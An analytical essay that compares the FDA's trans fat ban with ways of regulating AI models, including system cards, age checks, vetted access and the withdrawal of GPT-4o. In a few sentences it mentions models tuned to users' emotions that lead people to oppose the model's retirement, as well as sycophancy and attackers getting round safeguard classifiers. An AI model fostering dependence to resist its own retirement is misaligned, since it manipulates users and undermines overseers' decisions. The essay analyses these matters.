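Biscuits made without trans fat still need some other fat. In its analysis of the later rule on leftover uses, the FDA assumed the following mix of replacements, based partly on figures from the Grocery Manufacturers Association.

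| Replacement | Assumed share | How it does the job |
|---|---|---|
| Palm oil | 30% | Semi-solid without hydrogenation |
| High-oleic soybean oil | 25% | From soybeans bred for oleic acid, which resists going rancid |
| Fully hydrogenated oils | 10% | Hard, with almost no trans fat |
| Interesterified fats | 10% | A factory rearranges the fatty acids to change the melting point |
| Lard, tallow and butter | 10% | Naturally solid |
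| Other vegetable oils | 15% | Liquid, for frying and blending |

On average this mix was 39 per cent saturated fat, compared with 22 per cent for the PHOs it replaced. The agency expected 0.52 grams of saturated fat to replace each gram of trans fat removed from the diet, with unsaturated fats making up the rest.

Saturated fat seems to have risen less than that in practice. In New York's fast-food chains, it rose about 0.5 grams per purchase while trans fat fell 2.4 grams, or roughly a fifth of a gram for each gram of trans fat removed. *Cholesterol control beyond the clinic* reports that the combined amount of the two fats in French fries from major chains fell by more than half. Frying is an easy case, though, because it works with liquid oil, while pastry needs a solid fat.

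The benefit depended heavily on the substitute. In a 2009 analysis summarised by Hyseni and colleagues, Mozaffarian and Clarke used data from cohort studies to model someone who got 7.5 per cent of their calories from a PHO containing 20 per cent trans fat. They estimated that switching to soybean, canola or cottonseed oil would cut that person's risk of heart disease by 19 to 22 per cent. Palm oil would cut it by about 9 per cent, and butter would raise it by 0.5 per cent. For PHOs with more trans fat, they estimated that every replacement would lower the risk.

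The FDA did not regulate the substitutes, and it told commenters that the safety of those fats was outside the scope of the order. But it did estimate the health effect of replacing trans fat with each of eight other fats. It found a benefit from all of them, except in a few cases where it counted only LDL cholesterol and the replacement was high in saturated fat. The agency reasonably gave those exceptions little weight, since trans fat also lowers HDL.

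### What the FDA expected the ban to cost and save

The FDA estimated that removing PHOs would cost $6.2 billion over 20 years (range $2.8 billion to $11 billion) for new recipes, new labels and more expensive ingredients. It valued the benefits, in longer lives and lower medical bills, at $140 billion (range $11 billion to $440 billion). The lowest estimate of benefits was about the same as the highest estimate of costs, so the ban looked worthwhile on almost any combination.

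These were forecasts. The order applied to every state at once, so researchers have no group of counties without it to use as a comparison. This is a disadvantage of acting nationally, but delaying the ban in half the country to get better data would have been hard to defend.

For the later rule, the FDA estimated benefits of $61.5 million a year and costs of $24.5 million. The benefit figure is doubtful. The analysis took the 2003 intake of 4.6 grams and reduced it by two-thirds, to about 1.5 grams, but the agency's own estimate for 2012, before the ban, was already down to 1.0 gram.

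### Disclosures and partial limits for AI models

Researchers could track how a measure against trans fat changed the food supply, the levels in people's blood, and hospital admissions. Research on AI models has seldom gone beyond the first stage, which is measuring changes in the product itself.

The nearest thing to a food label for an AI model is a system card, in which a developer describes how it tested a new model and what risks it found. No published study appears to have measured whether system cards reduce harm or lead customers to choose safer models. They seem likely to achieve less than the trans fat label did. The label gave a single number, measured the same way for every brand, and a company could improve its number by changing the recipe. A system card may run to many pages, and each developer largely chooses its own tests. A standard score for sycophancy, measured by an outside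 laboratory and shown beside the model's name, would be closer to the trans fat label.

There are no measurements of how age limits affect harm either. OpenAI added an age check in 2023 to get ChatGPT back into Italy, but nobody seems to have published figures on whether fewer children used it afterwards or whether children were better off.

The same is true of vetted access, in which a developer supplies a model only to approved organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. This plausibly prevents some attacks, but prevented attacks leave no record. Officials also reportedly suspected that a group linked to China had gained access anyway.

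OpenAI introduced another partial limit in September 2025. If a ChatGPT conversation turned to sensitive or emotional subjects, the system could switch to a different model partway through, whatever the user had chosen. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) examined posts by people who wanted to keep GPT-4o and found that about 8 per cent were mainly about such interventions. Users often complained that the model had become more rigid or less capable. These posts are some evidence that users noticed the interventions, but they don't show whether fewer users came to harm.

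Developers publish figures about their safeguards, such as the success rate of over 99 per cent that Anthropic gives for Fable 5's new classifier. Such figures, like measurements of the trans fat in a biscuit, are useful and quick to get, but they don't show how many attackers gave up and how many found another way.

Better evidence would not be very hard to get, because developers often release new features to some users before others. If a company introduced an age check in a random half of its markets first, it could compare the rate of distressed conversations in the two halves within weeks. Laws that take effect on different dates in different states would allow the same comparison that researchers made between New York's counties.

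### The net effect of a withdrawal

Suppose that some measure does show a model to be harmful. The benefit of withdrawing it still depends on what its users do next, as it did with butter and soybean oil. The net effect is the harm removed minus the harm from whatever users turn to:

N = U × (h₀ − Σ sᵢhᵢ)

Here U is the number of users, h₀ is the yearly rate of serious harm from the old model, sᵢ is the share of users who move to substitute i, and hᵢ is the rate of harm from that substitute. Going without a chatbot counts as a substitute, since some people may lose help they needed.

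In an invented case, a chatbot has a million users and seriously harms 10 in every 100,000 of them each year. After its withdrawal, 80 per cent move to a newer model that harms 4 in 100,000. Another 15 per cent stop using chatbots and come to no harm. The last 5 per cent move to a companion app with few safeguards, which harms 40 in 100,000. The average across all the original users falls to 5.2 per 100,000, so the withdrawal prevents 48 serious harms a year.

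The benefit would shrink if more of the people who would have chosen the newer model went to the companion app, and it would disappear once the app's share reached about 18 per cent. The average may also be misleading, because the people who look for a replacement with fewer safeguards are probably the ones who were most attached to the old model and most at risk from it.

### What is known about people who lost GPT-4o

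Researchers have studied how people felt about losing GPT-4o much more closely than what they used afterwards. Wu collected 61,846 public posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, written between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 57,419 that were clear enough to classify, only 2.3 per cent were mainly about alternatives, such as another company's chatbot or access through the application programming interface (API).

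Around 40 per cent of the classified posts gave a reason for keeping the model, and a post could count under two reasons:

- 37 per cent of these cited trust or a continuing relationship.
- 31 per cent cited its conversational style or the quality of its answers.
- 28 per cent argued that nothing else was an equivalent substitute.
- 11 per cent cited personalised help or a shared history of working together.

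Wu concludes that users do not necessarily see a newer version as a replacement for the old one. That is fair for these users, but they chose to join a campaign. The posts came from only 6,270 accounts, which wrote almost ten each on average. The study does not cover the many people who moved to GPT-5 without posting about it. Wu also used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute, to classify the posts.

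*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) also quotes distressed users, including one "in full grief mode" and others who felt they had lost a friend. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) compared comments in Japanese and English. One Japanese user had cried all morning, while some English comments made the more practical complaint that the new model reasoned badly. The paper's examples were chosen for clarity, so they do not show how common each reaction was.

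The distress counts against the withdrawal, but it is also evidence of the dependence that worried GPT-4o's critics. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mentions a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. If so, the strength of the protest doesn't reliably show whether the model was good for the protesters, though it may show how much support they need while they adjust.

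The net effect also depends on whether the substitute was safer. OpenAI said that GPT-5 reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o, but the company was judging its own product. Users described the newer models as cold and robotic. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* set out to test such claims, which no earlier published study had measured, as far as its authors knew. It concluded that empathy had not changed, but a model can be just as empathetic and still be safer or more dangerous in a crisis.

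Some users had a third option, because OpenAI left fixed versions of GPT-4o available through its API and people could keep talking to one in another company's app. ChatGPT switched models when a conversation became sensitive, but other apps didn't have to. People who moved to those apps may therefore have kept GPT-4o and lost that safeguard. Nobody appears to have counted how many did so.

### Whether removing one model achieves anything

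The suspension of June 2026 is a clearer case, because the likely substitute was obvious. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, and the order did not cover the older Claude Opus 4.8, so most customers could go back to what they had been using the week before. An attacker could also switch, since Anthropic's later tests showed that other models could do what Fable 5 had done for Amazon's researchers. The suspension therefore had close to zero net effect on harm from that ability.

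This supports a common objection to withdrawing any model, that other models can do the same things. The trans fat case partly supports it too. If the FDA had banned only partially hydrogenated soybean oil, bakeries could have bought the cottonseed version, and their customers would have eaten much the same amount of trans fat. But the FDA banned all partially hydrogenated oils. The objection is a good reason not to single out one product, but it is a poor argument for leaving every product with the same fault on sale.

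The objection is also weaker when users are not looking for the harmful feature. Someone planning an attack will keep trying other models, but someone who became dependent on GPT-4o had probably just used ChatGPT's default model. When OpenAI changed the default, nearly everyone switched to the new one, and by January 2026 only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If the new default is safer, removing one very popular model can prevent a lot of harm even though similar ones remain available.

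One restriction can also change what other companies sell. According to *Cholesterol control beyond the clinic*, dozens of national restaurant chains stopped using artificial trans fat within two years of New York City's limits. By then California and 12 other jurisdictions had also passed similar laws. For that to happen with AI, other developers would have to know what the fault was. The Commerce Department never published its reasons for the June order, so other developers had nothing specific to fix.

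A regulator could test the objection before withdrawing a model by giving the dangerous tasks to the likely substitutes, as Anthropic did. It should record how often each model succeeds, not just whether it can. If the suspect model completes an attack in 60 per cent of attempts and the next best in 20 per cent, both can do it, but an attacker who switches will need three times as many attempts on average. That might stop an amateur but would barely hinder a well-funded group.
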